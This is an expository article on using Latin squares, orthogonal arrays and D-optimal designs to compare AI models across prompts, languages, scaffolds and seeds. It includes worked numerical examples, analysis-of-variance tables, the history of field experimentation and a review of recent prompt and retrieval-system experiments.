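# Latin squares and orthogonal arrays for comparing AI models across prompts, languages, scaffolds and seeds

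## How a Latin square separates the model from the test conditions

A Latin square is a table with as many rows and columns as it has different symbols, in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. Experimenters use it to compare several things when two other conditions also affect the result. The rows stand for the values of one condition, the columns for the values of the other, and the symbols for the things being compared. An orthogonal array extends the same kind of balance to more conditions. Agricultural researchers developed much of the method in the 1920s and 1930s. The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models, where the conditions are the wording of the prompt, the language of the questions, the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop) or the seed that fixes the random choices in the model's output.

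Test conditions can affect scores more than the choice of model does. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, put the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions to 12 language models under 26 ordinary test set-ups, which differed in the order of the answer options, the format of the prompt and the method of reading off the answer. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31 to 89 percent, and four of the 12 models came first under at least one set-up. The method of reading off the answer affected the results more than the wording did. Prompts alone can matter much less. On *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the median model's overall score moved by 0.034 across prompt variants, about 14 percent of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst of 15 models. Even so, models in the middle of that ranking, where scores were close, moved by several positions.

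### Nine runs in place of 27

In statistics, the *treatment* is the thing being compared, which here is the model version. A *nuisance factor* is anything else that affects the score but is not under study. *CreditAudit* (2026), a method for auditing language models, applies the term to variation in the test protocol, such as a change of system prompt. A *level* is one value of a factor, such as one prompt template or one language. A *condition* is one combination of nuisance levels, and a *run* is one model scored on a set of test items under one condition.

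Testing three models, A, B and C, on three prompts in three languages takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 runs with a *full factorial*, which runs every combination. The Latin square with rows ABC, BCA and CAB needs nine. Its rows are the prompts and its columns are the languages, so model B is tested on prompt 1 in language 2, prompt 2 in language 1 and prompt 3 in language 3.

To check whether nine runs are enough, suppose the true base score is 70. Model A scores 4 points below the base, model B matches it and model C scores 4 points above it. Prompts 1, 2 and 3 add −6, 0 and +6 points, and languages 1, 2 and 3 add +5, 0 and −5. These differences are *main effects*, meaning the effect of each level of a factor, averaged over the levels of the other factors. With no random noise, model A under prompt 1 in language 1 scores 70 − 4 − 6 + 5 = 65, and the other eight scores are calculated the same way.

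| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A: 65 | B: 64 | C: 63 | 64 |
| Prompt 2 | B: 75 | C: 74 | A: 61 | 70 |
| Prompt 3 | C: 85 | A: 72 | B: 71 | 76 |
| Language mean | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 |

In the first column alone, C scores 20 points higher than A, but the true gap is 8. The other 12 points are the difference between prompt 3, which C got in that language, and prompt 1, which A got. In the first row alone, A scores 2 points higher than C, because A had the easy language and C had the hard one.

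Averaging each model over its three runs removes both errors. Model A scored 65, 61 and 72, a mean of 66. B's mean is 70 and C's is 74, and all three means equal the true values. A's three runs used each prompt once, so the prompt effects in its total are −6 + 0 + 6 = 0. They also used each language once, so the language effects are 5 − 5 + 0 = 0. The effects also cancel for B and C.

*Blocking* means grouping the runs that share a level of a nuisance factor, so that the level's effect drops out of the comparison. Ordinary blocking handles one nuisance factor. *Randomized block designs*, a chapter in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes engineers who want to compare four doses of an implant in silicon wafers but know that no two firings of their furnace are alike. They put one wafer of each dose into every firing, so a hot firing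 raises the results for all four doses together. A Latin square blocks on two nuisance factors at once, but both must have exactly as many levels as there are models.

### The equation and the analysis of variance

The model for a Latin square is a sum:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \rho_i + \gamma_j + \tau_k + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the score, $\mu$ the overall mean, $\rho_i$ the effect of row (prompt) $i$, $\gamma_j$ the effect of column (language) $j$, $\tau_k$ the effect of treatment (model) $k$, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ random error. Each set of effects sums to zero. The score has three subscripts, but Montana State University's *Latin Square Designs* points out that any sum over the data needs to run over only two of them. This is because the square determines the model for each combination of prompt and language.

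The row, column and treatment effects are *orthogonal*, which means that the products of the model effect and the prompt effect in each of the nine runs add up to zero. Because each model is tested on each prompt exactly once, the sum of the products equals the product of the sums, (−4 + 0 + 4) × (−6 + 0 + 6). The same holds for models with languages and for prompts with languages. If prompt 3 had been 20 points easier, every model's mean would have risen by the same amount and the gaps between models would not have changed. The comparison needs no correction for differences in prompt difficulty, and plain averages are the least-squares estimates. If model A had instead been tested on prompt 3 twice and never on prompt 1, its mean would have been 4 points too high.

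This method can recover only differences. The textbook chapter *Row-Column Designs* notes that the data cannot show how much of the overall level comes from treatments, rows or columns. A mean of 70 might reflect good models on hard prompts or poor models on easy ones.

Orthogonality also lets the total variation in the scores split cleanly into parts, and the *analysis of variance* is the bookkeeping for that split. It squares each score's deviation from the overall mean, adds the squares, and assigns a share of the sum to each source. Each share comes with a number of *degrees of freedom*, the count of independent comparisons behind it. Three prompts allow two independent comparisons, and so do three languages or three models. In general a square of size $t$ has $t^2$ runs. The overall mean uses up one degree of freedom, and rows, columns and treatments use $t-1$ each, which leaves

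$$t^2 - 1 - 3(t-1) = (t-1)(t-2)$$

for the residual, the part that none of the three accounts for. When $t$ is 3 that is 2, and when $t$ is 4 it is 6.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Sum of squares | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2 | 216 | 108 |
| Languages | 2 | 150 | 75 |
| Models | 2 | 96 | 48 |
| Residual | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 462 | |

The residual is zero because the example contains no noise, but the table still shows the benefit of blocking. If the tester had made the same nine runs without recording prompt or language, the 366 units due to prompts and languages would have counted as error, with a mean square of 61 on 6 degrees of freedom. That is larger than the models' mean square of 48, so a real gap of 8 points would have looked like chance.

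In real data, some variation remains after the row, column and treatment effects are removed. *Methods of Field Experimentation and the Statistical Analysis of the Results* (Wishart, 1932) analyses a sugar-beet trial on a 4 by 4 grid of plots, with three nitrogen fertilisers and a control without nitrogen. The treatment mean square was 10,335 and the error mean square, on 6 degrees of freedom, was 359. The two should have been about equal if the fertilisers had made no difference, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a ratio near 29. All three fertilisers raised the yield, with no detectable difference between them. Rows and columns accounted for about 93 percent of the variation that was not due to treatment. With that variation left in, the error mean square would have been around 2,650.

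The same calculation works outside agriculture. Feature Column's *Latin Squares in Practice and in Theory I* applies it to five rocket propellants, mixed by five operators from five batches of raw material. The ratio of the propellant mean square to the error mean square is 7.74, with 4 and 12 degrees of freedom. If the propellants burned alike, a ratio at least that large would occur about 0.28 percent of the time.

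A small Latin square needs few runs, but it also leaves few degrees of freedom for the residual. The tester can therefore estimate the noise only roughly, and the margin of error must be wide to allow for that. In the table below, $s$ is the estimated noise of a single run, and the last column gives the half-width of a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two models.

| Size of square | Runs | Runs in full factorial | Residual degrees of freedom | Half-width of interval |
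|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 27 | 2 | 3.5 s |
| 4 by 4 | 16 | 64 | 6 | 1.7 s |
| 5 by 5 | 25 | 125 | 12 | 1.4 s |

The score of a model that gets 70 percent of questions right will vary by about 2 points between batches of 500 fresh questions. With that much noise, a single 3 by 3 square would only just separate A from C, although their true gap is 8 points. Replicating the square or using a larger one helps a great deal.

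### Building a square and shuffling it

Leonhard Euler began the general theory of Latin squares in the eighteenth century and filled the cells with Latin letters, hence the name. The statistician Ronald Fisher brought the squares into field trials at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, because fertility varies across a field in two directions. One of his squares, five plots by five of forest trees, was planted on a Welsh hillside at Beddgelert in 1929, according to BYU-Idaho's *Latin Square*. Fisher wanted both to make the comparison more precise and to obtain a valid estimate of how imprecise it still was. In a later note to *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), he remarked that experimenters had tended to confuse these two purposes.

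An easy way to construct a Latin square is to write the symbols in any order along the top row, then make each new row by shifting the row above one place to the right and moving its last symbol to the front. *Row-Column Designs* adds that a shift of any fixed number of places also works if that number and the size of the square have no common factor other than 1. The square in the example uses a shift of two, which for three symbols is the same as shifting one place to the left.

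The tester then puts the rows in a random order, keeping each row intact, and does the same with the columns. If the draw for the rows is 3, 1, 2, the example's square becomes CAB, ABC, BCA. If the draw for the columns is then 2, 1, 3, it becomes ACB, BAC, CBA. Each model still appears once in every row and column. From a given starting square, this procedure can produce all twelve possible squares for three symbols, but only some of the possible squares for larger sizes. NIST relays a recommendation to pick a square at random from those available and then randomise the order of the runs as well. Run order matters for AI tests too. If a provider updates the software behind a hosted model midway through testing, and the tester ran all of A's conditions first and all of C's last, the effect of the update will look like a difference between A and C.

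Shuffling is worthwhile even when the unshuffled square is already balanced, because it lets us judge how far to trust the result. *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (Fisher, 1925) shows this with data from a field on which every strip had received the same treatment. Fisher attached five dummy letters to 20 strips of mangolds, a fodder beet. Any difference between the letters was therefore pure error, and he could compare the estimated error with the true one. With the letters shuffled inside each block of five strips, the estimated standard error was 88.7 and the true value 92.0. He then considered the neat order ABCDE, EDCBA, ABCDE, EDCBA. Fertility on this land ran strongly in one direction, and the neat order would have given smaller errors than the shuffled one. Fisher still rejected it, because the differences between strips with the same letter would no longer have been a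 fair sample of the errors in comparing letters, so nobody could have known how far to trust the result.

The same thing happens in Latin squares. Yates's *A Fresh Look at the Basic Principles of the Design and Analysis* discusses the Knut-Vik square, a 5 by 5 arrangement in which each letter moves across the field like a chess knight. Tests on uniform fields had shown it to be more accurate than a random square. But after row and column differences are removed, a fixed amount of variation remains, with 4 degrees of freedom for the treatments and 12 for the error estimate. Any soil variation that the layout keeps out of the treatments must go into the error estimate, so the more accurate experiment appears less accurate. Diagonal squares, which the cyclic recipe produces before shuffling, have the opposite problem, with larger errors and an error estimate that is too small.

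Unlike plots of land, prompts and languages have neighbours only if the tester puts them in order. A tester might naturally list prompts from terse to detailed and languages from the best-resourced to the least. An unshuffled cyclic square then places each model along a diagonal of that ordered table, so any peculiarity of detailed prompts in poorly resourced languages affects the models in a pattern that the tester chose, knowingly or not. Shuffling the square makes the pattern random, so the error estimate can allow for it.

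A randomly drawn square can still favor some models by chance. Yates concedes this and thinks Fisher neglected it. He argues that experimenters care far more about the square they drew than about the average over all possible squares, and he advises discarding any square with an obvious pattern. For 5 by 5 squares, this hardly affects the error estimate, because only one in 672 is diagonal. The advice doesn't help with three models, because all twelve possible squares are diagonal.

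### The assumption that holds it together

Every result so far depends on *additivity*, the assumption that a score is a sum of separate effects plus noise. Prompt 3 added 6 points, relative to the average prompt, to the scores of A, B and C alike. If it had added 2 points for A and 10 for C, there would have been an *interaction*, which is the amount by which one factor's effect changes with the level of another. The equation above has no term for interactions, either between the two nuisance factors or between a nuisance factor and the treatment. NIST lists this as a disadvantage of the design.

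Yates defended additivity as a working assumption that experimenters adopt after long experience with their material, and he warned that one small experiment offers very weak evidence for replacing it. Agronomists had that experience with beet, but testers of AI models mostly lack it because the models change every few months. There are also already reasons to doubt additivity for these models. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) chose its three open-weight models partly because small changes in wording and language affect them. That sensitivity alone would not be a problem, since blocking is designed to handle it. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which covers four language models acting as graders, nine prompting strategies and 27 languages, is harder to reconcile with additivity because its title states an interaction.

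A Latin square provides little evidence about whether a prompt suits one model in particular, because each model is tested on each prompt only once, in a single language. Part of this interaction is aliased with the difference between models, meaning that the two cannot be separated using these runs. Fisher and the statistician Jerzy Neyman fell out in 1935 over how much that matters. For AI evaluation, the question is what the balance still guarantees when a prompt, language or scaffold helps one model more than another.

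Experimenters disagree about which combinations of test conditions to run. Some run a small balanced fraction, because main effects are usually larger than interactions and the runs they save can go to more models or test items. Others would run every combination, so that they can measure interactions instead of assuming they are negligible. A third group argues that the prompts and languages in any test are only a sample of those users will bring, so testers should draw conditions at random and count the variation between them as part of the uncertainty.

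## The case for a small balanced set of runs

A test of four models with four prompts, four languages, four scaffolds and four seeds has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible runs. At 500 questions per run, a full factorial design, which runs every combination, needs 512,000 answers. A plan built from Latin squares needs only 16 runs and 8,000 answers, and tests every model once with each prompt, each language, each scaffold and each seed.

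Advocates of small plans would question the value of the other 1,008 runs. Apart from the overall mean, the full factorial has 1,023 degrees of freedom. The main effects of the five factors use 15 of these, and interactions between two factors use 90. The remaining 918 belong to interactions among three or more factors. For example, a prompt might help model A more than model B by an amount that depends on the language. If such effects are nearly always small, about 90 percent of the comparisons in the full factorial measure negligible effects. The extra runs do reduce random noise, but a tester can get much the same reduction by asking more questions in each of the 16 runs.

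Statisticians call this assumption *effect sparsity*. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) describes it as the principle that only a small number of factors drive the response, and notes that it has long guided designs that run part of a full factorial. Experimenters usually also assume that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor interactions. Both assumptions are generalisations from experience, so people in a new field have to check them.

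A balanced plan also gives more precise comparisons from the same number of runs. Suppose a tester has four factors with three levels each and can make nine runs. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline takes 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 runs, but comparing a new prompt with the baseline prompt uses only two of them. In a balanced plan of nine runs, every level of every factor appears three times, so each comparison is between two averages of three runs and has a third of the variance. To match that, the one-at-a-time tester would have to make every run three times, 27 in all, and the result would still hold only for the baseline language and scaffold.

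### Adding factors with more squares

The nine-run square with rows ABC, BCA and CAB blocks on prompt and language. To add the scaffold as a third nuisance factor, the tester overlays a second Latin square, with rows 123, 312 and 231, whose numbers give the scaffold for each cell. Two Latin squares are *orthogonal* if overlaying them produces every pair of symbols exactly once. These two are orthogonal, so each model runs with each scaffold once.

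The table takes the scores from the earlier example and supposes that scaffolds 1, 2 and 3 add −3, 0 and +3 points.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A, scaffold 1: 62 | B, scaffold 2: 64 | C, scaffold 3: 66 |
| Prompt 2 | B, scaffold 3: 78 | C, scaffold 1: 71 | A, scaffold 2: 61 |
| Prompt 3 | C, scaffold 2: 85 | A, scaffold 3: 75 | B, scaffold 1: 68 |

The means for A, B and C are still 66, 70 and 74, the true values. The tester has balanced a third nuisance factor without any extra runs.

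Four levels allow a third square. Rubin, Bright and colleagues print three squares of order 4 (four rows and four columns), each orthogonal to the other two. In the 16 runs below, the first square gives the model (letters A to D), the second the scaffold (numbers) and the third the seed (letters w to z).

| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Language 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A 1 w | B 2 x | C 3 y | D 4 z |
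| Prompt 2 | B 3 z | A 4 y | D 1 x | C 2 w |
| Prompt 3 | C 4 x | D 3 w | A 2 z | B 1 y |
| Prompt 4 | D 2 y | C 1 z | B 4 w | A 3 x |

Model A's four runs, for instance, use each of the four prompts, languages, scaffolds and seeds once. However, seed may not behave like a factor with levels, because seed 1 need not mean the same thing for two different models.

With $k$ factors of $t$ levels each, counting the model, the earlier count of residual degrees of freedom becomes

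$$t^2 - 1 - k(t-1) = (t-1)(t+1-k).$$

This reaches zero when $k = t + 1$.

| Levels | Factors | Runs | Full factorial | Residual degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 3,125 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 49 | 16,807 | 18 |

With zero degrees of freedom left for error, the main effects fit the scores perfectly, whatever the scores are, so the tester cannot estimate the error from what is left over. The spread of answers across questions within each run still gives an idea of the sampling noise, but the tester cannot tell from the 16 scores whether additivity has failed. Going from four levels to five takes nine more runs and leaves 4 degrees of freedom for error. The 95 percent interval for the difference between two models then has a half-width of about 1.8 times the noise of a single run, compared with 1.4 for a 5 by 5 square with only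 two nuisance factors.

### Which sizes have orthogonal squares

A set of mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order $t$ can have at most $t-1$ members. Renaming the symbols in each square so that its first row reads 1, 2, 3 and so on does not affect orthogonality. The first cell of the second row then cannot hold a 1, because there is already a 1 above it. No two squares can hold the same symbol in that cell, because their first rows already produce every pair of equal symbols. Each square therefore needs a different one of the remaining $t-1$ symbols.

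When $t$ is prime, a simple formula reaches this limit. With rows, columns and symbols numbered from 0, each multiplier $a$ from 1 to $t-1$ gives a square whose cells hold the remainder of $a \times \text{row} + \text{column}$ after division by $t$. Different multipliers give orthogonal squares. If a cell holds $x$ in the square for $a$ and $y$ in the square for $b$, then $x - y$ equals $(a-b) \times \text{row}$, up to multiples of $t$. Because $t$ is prime, this equation has exactly one solution for the row, and the row then fixes the column. So each pair $(x, y)$ occurs in exactly one cell.

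The recipe fails for 4 levels because 2 × 2 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 4, but it works with a different arithmetic on four symbols, known as a finite field. *Improved Lower Bounds for Mutually Orthogonal Latin Squares (MOLS) at 33 Orders* (Rosin, 2026) notes that such fields give the full set of $t-1$ squares whenever $t$ is a power of a prime, which covers 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 13 levels.

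No orthogonal pair of Latin squares exists for order 6, but at least one exists for every larger order. According to Rubin and colleagues, Euler could build a pair for every odd order and every multiple of 4. He knew that order 2 was impossible, and his methods failed for order 6. He conjectured that no pair exists for 2, 6, 10, 14 or any later number in that sequence. He was right about 2 and 6, but R. C. Bose, E. T. Parker and S. S. Shrikhande disproved the rest of the conjecture in 1960, according to Theorem of the Day.

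Mathematicians still don't know how many squares most other orders allow. For order 10, the maximum is between two and six, and whether three exist is an open problem, according to *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (2026). Rosin used the language model GPT-6 Astra to construct larger sets than previously known for 33 orders, including four squares of order 22. Together with earlier results, these sets prove that every order above 10 has at least four.

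A balanced design with 36 runs can compare six models across two six-level nuisance factors, but not three. With ten models and 100 runs, three ten-level factors are possible. A tester who has six models and wants a third factor will usually find it easier to add a seventh model, perhaps an older version as a reference point, or to drop one.

### Orthogonal arrays and strength

A square is convenient for showing two nuisance factors but becomes clumsy with four, so the plan can instead be written as a list with one row per run and one column per factor. The first row of the nine-run plan above would be prompt 1, language 1, model A, scaffold 1. *Orthogonal Arrays* (Lin and Stufken, 2025) defines an *orthogonal array* as a list in which any $s$ columns contain every combination of their levels equally often, where $s$ is the *strength* of the array.

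A Latin square can be written as an orthogonal array of strength 2 with one line per run and three columns, for prompt, language and model. Any two of these columns contain every pair of values once. Each prompt is paired once with each language because each cell of the square is one run. Each model is paired once with each prompt because it appears once in each row of the square, and once with each language because it appears once in each column of the square. A second orthogonal square adds a fourth column to the array and a third adds a fifth, and any two array columns still contain every pair once.

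Greater strength requires more runs. In an array of strength $s$ for factors with $t$ levels, each of the $t^s$ level combinations of any $s$ factors appears equally often, so the number of runs is a multiple of $t^s$. The table gives the smallest arrays for five factors at four levels.

| Strength | Runs | What the plan can separate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | Main effects from one another |
| 3 | 64 | Main effects from two-factor interactions as well |
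| 4 | 256 | Two-factor interactions from one another as well |
| 5 | 1,024 | Everything, since this is the full factorial |

Going from 16 runs to 64 matters most if nuisance factors interact with each other. At strength 2, an interaction between prompt and language can bias the estimated difference between models. An interaction between model and prompt cannot, because every model is tested on every prompt equally often, but it can bias the estimated effects of language, scaffold and seed. At strength 3, no two-factor interaction can bias any main effect. Some two-factor interactions are still aliased with each other, so the 64 runs cannot estimate all of them separately. A tester who wants to know which prompts favour which models, without assuming that the other two-factor interactions are negligible, needs strength 4. Strength 3 takes fewer runs when factors have only two levels. Yu,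 Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, point out that seven such factors fit into 16 runs at strength 3, compared with 128 for the full factorial.

Strength also helps a tester who does not know in advance which factors matter. If an array has strength 3 and effects are sparse, so that only three factors affect the score, the runs contain a full factorial in those three, whichever they are. For example, if scaffold and seed prove irrelevant in a 64-run plan of this kind, the runs are a complete test of every model with every prompt in every language.

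The statistician C. R. Rao introduced orthogonal arrays in the 1940s for experiments that run only part of a full factorial. In 1961, George Box and J. Stuart Hunter provided a way to grade such plans by their *resolution*, a number $R$ such that no effect involving $c$ factors is aliased with an effect involving fewer than $R - c$ factors. For the standard two-level fractions, resolution is one more than the strength. A plan of resolution V does not alias main effects with any effect involving fewer than four factors, or two-factor interactions with each other. The experimenter can then decide which effects are safe to ignore and choose a plan with just enough resolution for the rest. Lin and Stufken cite a 1980 result by Cheng that an array of strength 2 is universally optimal for estimating main effects if there are no interactions, which means that no other plan with the same number of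 runs is more precise by the usual measures.

Genichi Taguchi's methods brought orthogonal arrays into Japanese industry from the 1950s, and later into American industry. Jiang, Legrand and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of the Taguchi Method and Evolutionary Optimization in Multivariate Testing*, explain the reasoning using a web page that has four elements with three options each. An experimenter tests nine of the 81 possible versions and averages the results for each option. The effects of the other elements cancel, as in a Latin square. The experimenter then picks the option with the best average for each element, even if that combination wasn't one of the nine tested.

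In their simulations, when the elements had independent effects and there was enough traffic, the predicted page was better than any page in the array. When pairs of elements interacted, the predicted page was no longer significantly better than the best one already tested, and an evolutionary search found better pages. One of the authors worked for the company that sells that search method, but the failure is expected, because adding up main effects gives the wrong answer for a combination whose parts interact.

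### When the numbers of levels do not match

Real tests rarely have the same number of models, prompts and languages. Arrays with mixed levels cover some of these cases. Lin and Stufken give one with 12 runs for four factors at two levels and one factor at three. Other cases have no balanced fraction. With three models, four prompts and seven languages, balance between models and prompts requires a multiple of 12 runs, between models and languages a multiple of 21, and between prompts and languages a multiple of 28. The smallest number that satisfies all three is 84, the size of the full factorial.

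A *near-balanced* plan makes the counts as equal as whole numbers allow. In this example, 28 runs could cover each pair of prompt and language once, with each model in nine or ten of them. Within a language, two models would get one run each and the third would get two. Plain averages would slightly underrate a model that had more than its share of runs in hard languages, so the tester fits all the effects together by least squares. This corrects for the imbalance but makes the estimates slightly less precise.

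A *D-optimal* plan leaves the choice of runs to a computer. The tester first writes down the effects to estimate, which here might be the overall mean and 11 independent main-effect comparisons. Each possible run becomes a row of numbers that encodes its levels, and the chosen rows form a matrix $X$. The computer looks for the set of runs with the largest value of

$$\det(X^\top X).$$

A larger determinant means a smaller joint confidence region for all the estimates. An exchange algorithm starts with an arbitrary set of runs, swaps in a different level or run wherever that raises the determinant, and stops when no swap does. The method works for any number of runs at least as large as the number of unknown effects, and the tester can exclude impossible combinations. But the plan is optimal only for the effects on the tester's list. If the list leaves out an interaction, the chosen runs may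 not let the tester estimate it.

### What small plans have found in AI research

Ordinary two-level arrays don't let prompt writers limit the number of components in each prompt. They switch each component on in half of the runs, so with 15 candidate components a typical prompt would contain seven or eight. Xie and colleagues wanted exactly three per prompt, which allows 455 prompts, and could test only 21. For perfect balance, each component would appear 4.2 times and each pair 0.6 times. The nearest whole numbers are four or five appearances for each component and at most one for each pair. The team compared several ways of choosing the 21 prompts, using one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 school mathematics problems.

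All three plans tuned with a small pilot identified the same two harmful components. One told the model to define variables and set up equations, and the other told it to organise the information in a table or list. With no added components, the model got about 83 percent of new problems right. On those problems, eight of the nine plans correctly predicted a set of three components that would lower accuracy, and the drops ranged from 4.2 to 7.1 points. Helpful components were much harder to find. The best plan's choice added 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

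A random selection of 21 prompts did about as well on the new problems as one of the tuned plans. Xie and colleagues attribute this to luck, since the random plan estimated some components far less precisely than others. A nearly balanced plan without the tuning identified only one component. The experiment is good evidence that 21 runs out of 455 can find large effects, but weaker evidence that careful balance is responsible.

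The prompt experiment by Yu and colleagues used balance for a different purpose. They asked one model, deepseek-v4pro, to prove a standard result in statistics and varied four features of the prompt, each with two levels. Two were treatments: whether the description of the model's role came before or after the problem, and whether the prompt included formulas. The other two, prompt length and the precision of the role description, were nuisance factors. They ran all 16 combinations eight times each, for 128 responses. Because this was a full factorial design, any saving came from stopping early.

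Their plan separated the treatment effects from the nuisance effects and from the interactions between treatments and nuisance factors. Four of the eight batches were enough to show that the treatment effects were below a threshold set in advance, while three rival procedures used all eight without reaching that conclusion. Each response earned up to six points for the proof, minus one point per thousand tokens. On that scale, the estimated coefficients were −0.055 for the position of the role and 0.283 for formulas. Because the levels are coded as −1 and +1, the gap between prompts with and without formulas is twice the coefficient, or about 0.57 points. Readers may disagree about whether that gap is negligible, and the estimate comes from a single exercise.

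Cost is a stronger reason to use a small set of runs when the system is large. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied systems that look up documents before a language model answers a question. Eight stages with two to five options each gave 30,720 combinations. They estimated that running them all would take more than 40,000 hours of GPU time and about $600,000 in model fees. Instead, they drew up a D-optimal plan with 242 runs, enough to estimate all the main effects and the interactions between all 28 pairs of stages.

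They completed 167 of the 242 planned runs. They dropped 63 that used a slow indexing method, after a separate test showed no measurable benefit from it, and another 12 timed out. A plan with few spare runs can be fragile. Main effects and pairwise interactions together have 232 parameters, so the original plan had ten runs to spare, and the 167 completed runs were too few to estimate every parameter.

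The results only partly support effect sparsity. Only two of the 28 pairwise interactions in retrieval quality remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but they were not small. One of them, between the embedding model (which turns text into vectors for searching) and the reranker (which reorders the search results), accounted for about 11 percent of the variation, more than the reranker's main effect at 9 percent. This comparison is rough because the plan was not balanced, so the shares overlap. If gains simply added up, the three best single improvements to retrieval would have produced a 47 percent gain, but a system that combined them gained 17 percent. For faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved documents support the answer, the separate gains implied an improvement of 28 percent, and the best full system achieved 32 percent.

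*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) is the cleanest test of the rules of thumb. Sengupta trained small language models with five optional changes to their architecture and training. He ran a balanced 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two seeds. The fraction has resolution V, so main effects are aliased only with four-factor interactions, and two-factor interactions only with three-factor ones. The outcome was loss, a measure of prediction error.

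Four of the five changes reduced the average loss, by 0.098, 0.051, 0.037 and 0.019. The largest interaction estimate was 0.012, so the main effects were generally larger. But the effects were not sparse, since ten of the 15 estimates, including six of the ten for interactions, were larger than the margin of error. An interaction of 0.012 means that switching on one change alters the benefit of another by about 0.024, which is more than the 0.019 reduction from the fourth-best change.

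This also affected the error estimate. With one seed, the 16 runs were just enough to estimate 16 coefficients, which left no degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. Sengupta first inferred the noise from the spread of the estimated effects, a standard workaround that assumes most effects are really zero. This gave a noise estimate of about 0.020 for a single run. Repeating the runs with a second seed, along with a few extra repeats, gave 0.0036. The workaround had counted real effects as noise, which hid several of them.

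The fifth change was a gate in the model's attention layers. When Sengupta switched it on and left everything else at the baseline, the loss fell by 0.019, so someone who tested one change at a time would have kept it. But averaged over the balanced set of combinations, the gate made almost no difference.

Of these four experiments, the first two vary prompts, the third varies parts of a system, and the fourth varies how models are built and trained. None of them compares model versions across prompts, languages or scaffolds.

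| Study | What varied | Possible combinations | Combinations run | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Prompt components, three at a time | 455 | 21 per plan | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Yu and colleagues | Four features of a prompt | 16 | 16, eight times each | deepseek-v4pro |
| Levy and colleagues | Eight stages of a retrieval system | 30,720 | 167 | GPT-5.1 writes the answers |
| Sengupta | Five changes to architecture and training | 32 | 16, twice each | Small models trained for the study |

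Their support for small plans in model comparisons is therefore indirect. They show that a fraction of the runs can be enough to detect large main effects, but not that models respond alike to a change of prompt or scaffold. One result from Levy and colleagues suggests that models may respond differently. In a side experiment outside the 167 runs, a stronger answer-writing model helped the simplest retrieval system far more than the most elaborate one, so the gap between the two models depended on the software around them.

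## The case for running every combination

Advocates of *full crossing*, which means running every model under every condition, argue that most automated tests don't need Latin squares, which were a compromise for farmland. A plot can grow only one variety of wheat with one dose of fertiliser in a season, so any other combination has to go on another plot, with different soil. But a tester can put the same question to every model, in every wording and language. Asking it once doesn't change how hard it is the next time, unless the models keep a memory between calls. The argument doesn't extend to human grading, since no grader can read everything.

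Large field experiments are also less precise, because more combinations need larger blocks, and larger blocks contain more uneven soil. For this reason Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, called the rapid growth in the number of combinations the chief practical difficulty of factorial field trials. From Rothamsted's trials, he assumed that moving from small Latin squares to a large factorial doubled the error variance per plot. In an AI test, each question is a block that can hold all the combinations, whether there are 27 or 1,000, so adding combinations doesn't reduce precision in this way. Yates expected factorial experiments to be even more useful in subjects where the material is more uniform than soil.

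### Studying factors in each other's presence

Yates imagined a country that takes up a new crop, such as sugar beet. One team looks for the best variety and another for the best fertiliser. The fertiliser team has to choose a variety for its trials, and after three years the other team announces a better one. The fertiliser team can argue that the two varieties probably respond to fertiliser in the same way, but it has no proof. It can also object that the variety trials used a dose of fertiliser that nobody will recommend.

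Growing every variety with every dose prevents this dispute. If the varieties respond alike to dose, each plot contributes to both the comparison of varieties and the comparison of doses. If they respond differently, the experimenters find out in time to avoid recommending the wrong combination. Yates added that a new variety's main advantage may be its ability to use heavy doses, which a trial at the usual dose would not reveal.

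*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that when one team tests model A with its best scaffold and another tests model B with its own best scaffold, the difference in their scores reflects both the models and the scaffolds. The study therefore ran five models with each of three scaffolds on the same tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

One of Yates's own examples was a trial of peas. Each yield below is the total from six plots, in pounds.

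| | No nitrogen | Nitrogen | Gain from nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No potash | 317.3 | 365.1 | 47.8 |
| Potash | 307.5 | 327.1 | 19.6 |

The average gain from nitrogen was 33.7 pounds, but the gain was 28.2 pounds smaller with potash than without it. If that difference was real, an experimenter who had tested nitrogen only on land with potash would have underestimated its average benefit. The interaction was not statistically significant, so Yates recommended using the average gain unless other trials showed the same pattern. The separate gains with and without potash each use half the plots, so their standard errors are $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as the average's.

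Yates also calculated the gain in efficiency. With 54 plots, an experimenter can test three fertilisers in separate trials of 18 plots each, or in one factorial trial where every comparison uses all 54 plots. The factorial trial is three times as efficient if the error variance per plot is the same, and still 50 percent more efficient if greater soil variation doubles that variance. Orthogonal arrays share this advantage over testing one factor at a time.

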